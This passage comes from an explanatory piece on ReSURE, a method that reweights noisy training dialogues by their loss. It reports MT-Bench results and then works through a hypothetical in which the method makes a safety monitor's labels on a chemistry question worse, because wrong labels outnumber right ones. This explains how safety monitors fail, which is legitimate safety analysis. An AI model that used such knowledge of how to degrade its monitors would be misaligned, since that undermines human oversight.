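with a lower limit so that no example disappears completely. If μ is 1 and σ is 0.5, then τ is 1.5, and an example with a loss of 3 gets a weight of about 0.37. Grouping by length keeps the method from treating long dialogues as unreliable merely because they are harder.

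ReSURE improved general dialogue quality. A small Llama model scored 7.13 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT, which the researchers class as a normal-quality dataset, lowered the score to 6.08, while ReSURE raised it to 7.83. ReSURE's weights may explain only part of such gains. On another dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 6.97 and ReSURE 7.29, but ReSURE still scored 7.19 without its loss statistics.

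ReSURE's tests didn't cover safety labels or refusals, and the method could make the chemistry example worse. Once the monitor scores the question at 0.86, each of the 60 wrong labels has a loss of 0.15, while each of the 10 correct ones has a loss of 1.95. With τ at 1, ReSURE treats the correct labels as unreliable and gives them a weight of about 0.39, which raises the question's score to 0.94.

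Du and colleagues start with 640 high-quality dialogues, and a safety team could similarly start with a small set of trusted turn labels. If the monitor then scored the question at 0.1, the wrong labels would have high losses and get a weight of about 0.27 each. But the 60 wrong labels would still add up to about 16, against 10 for the correct ones, so training would push the score back up.
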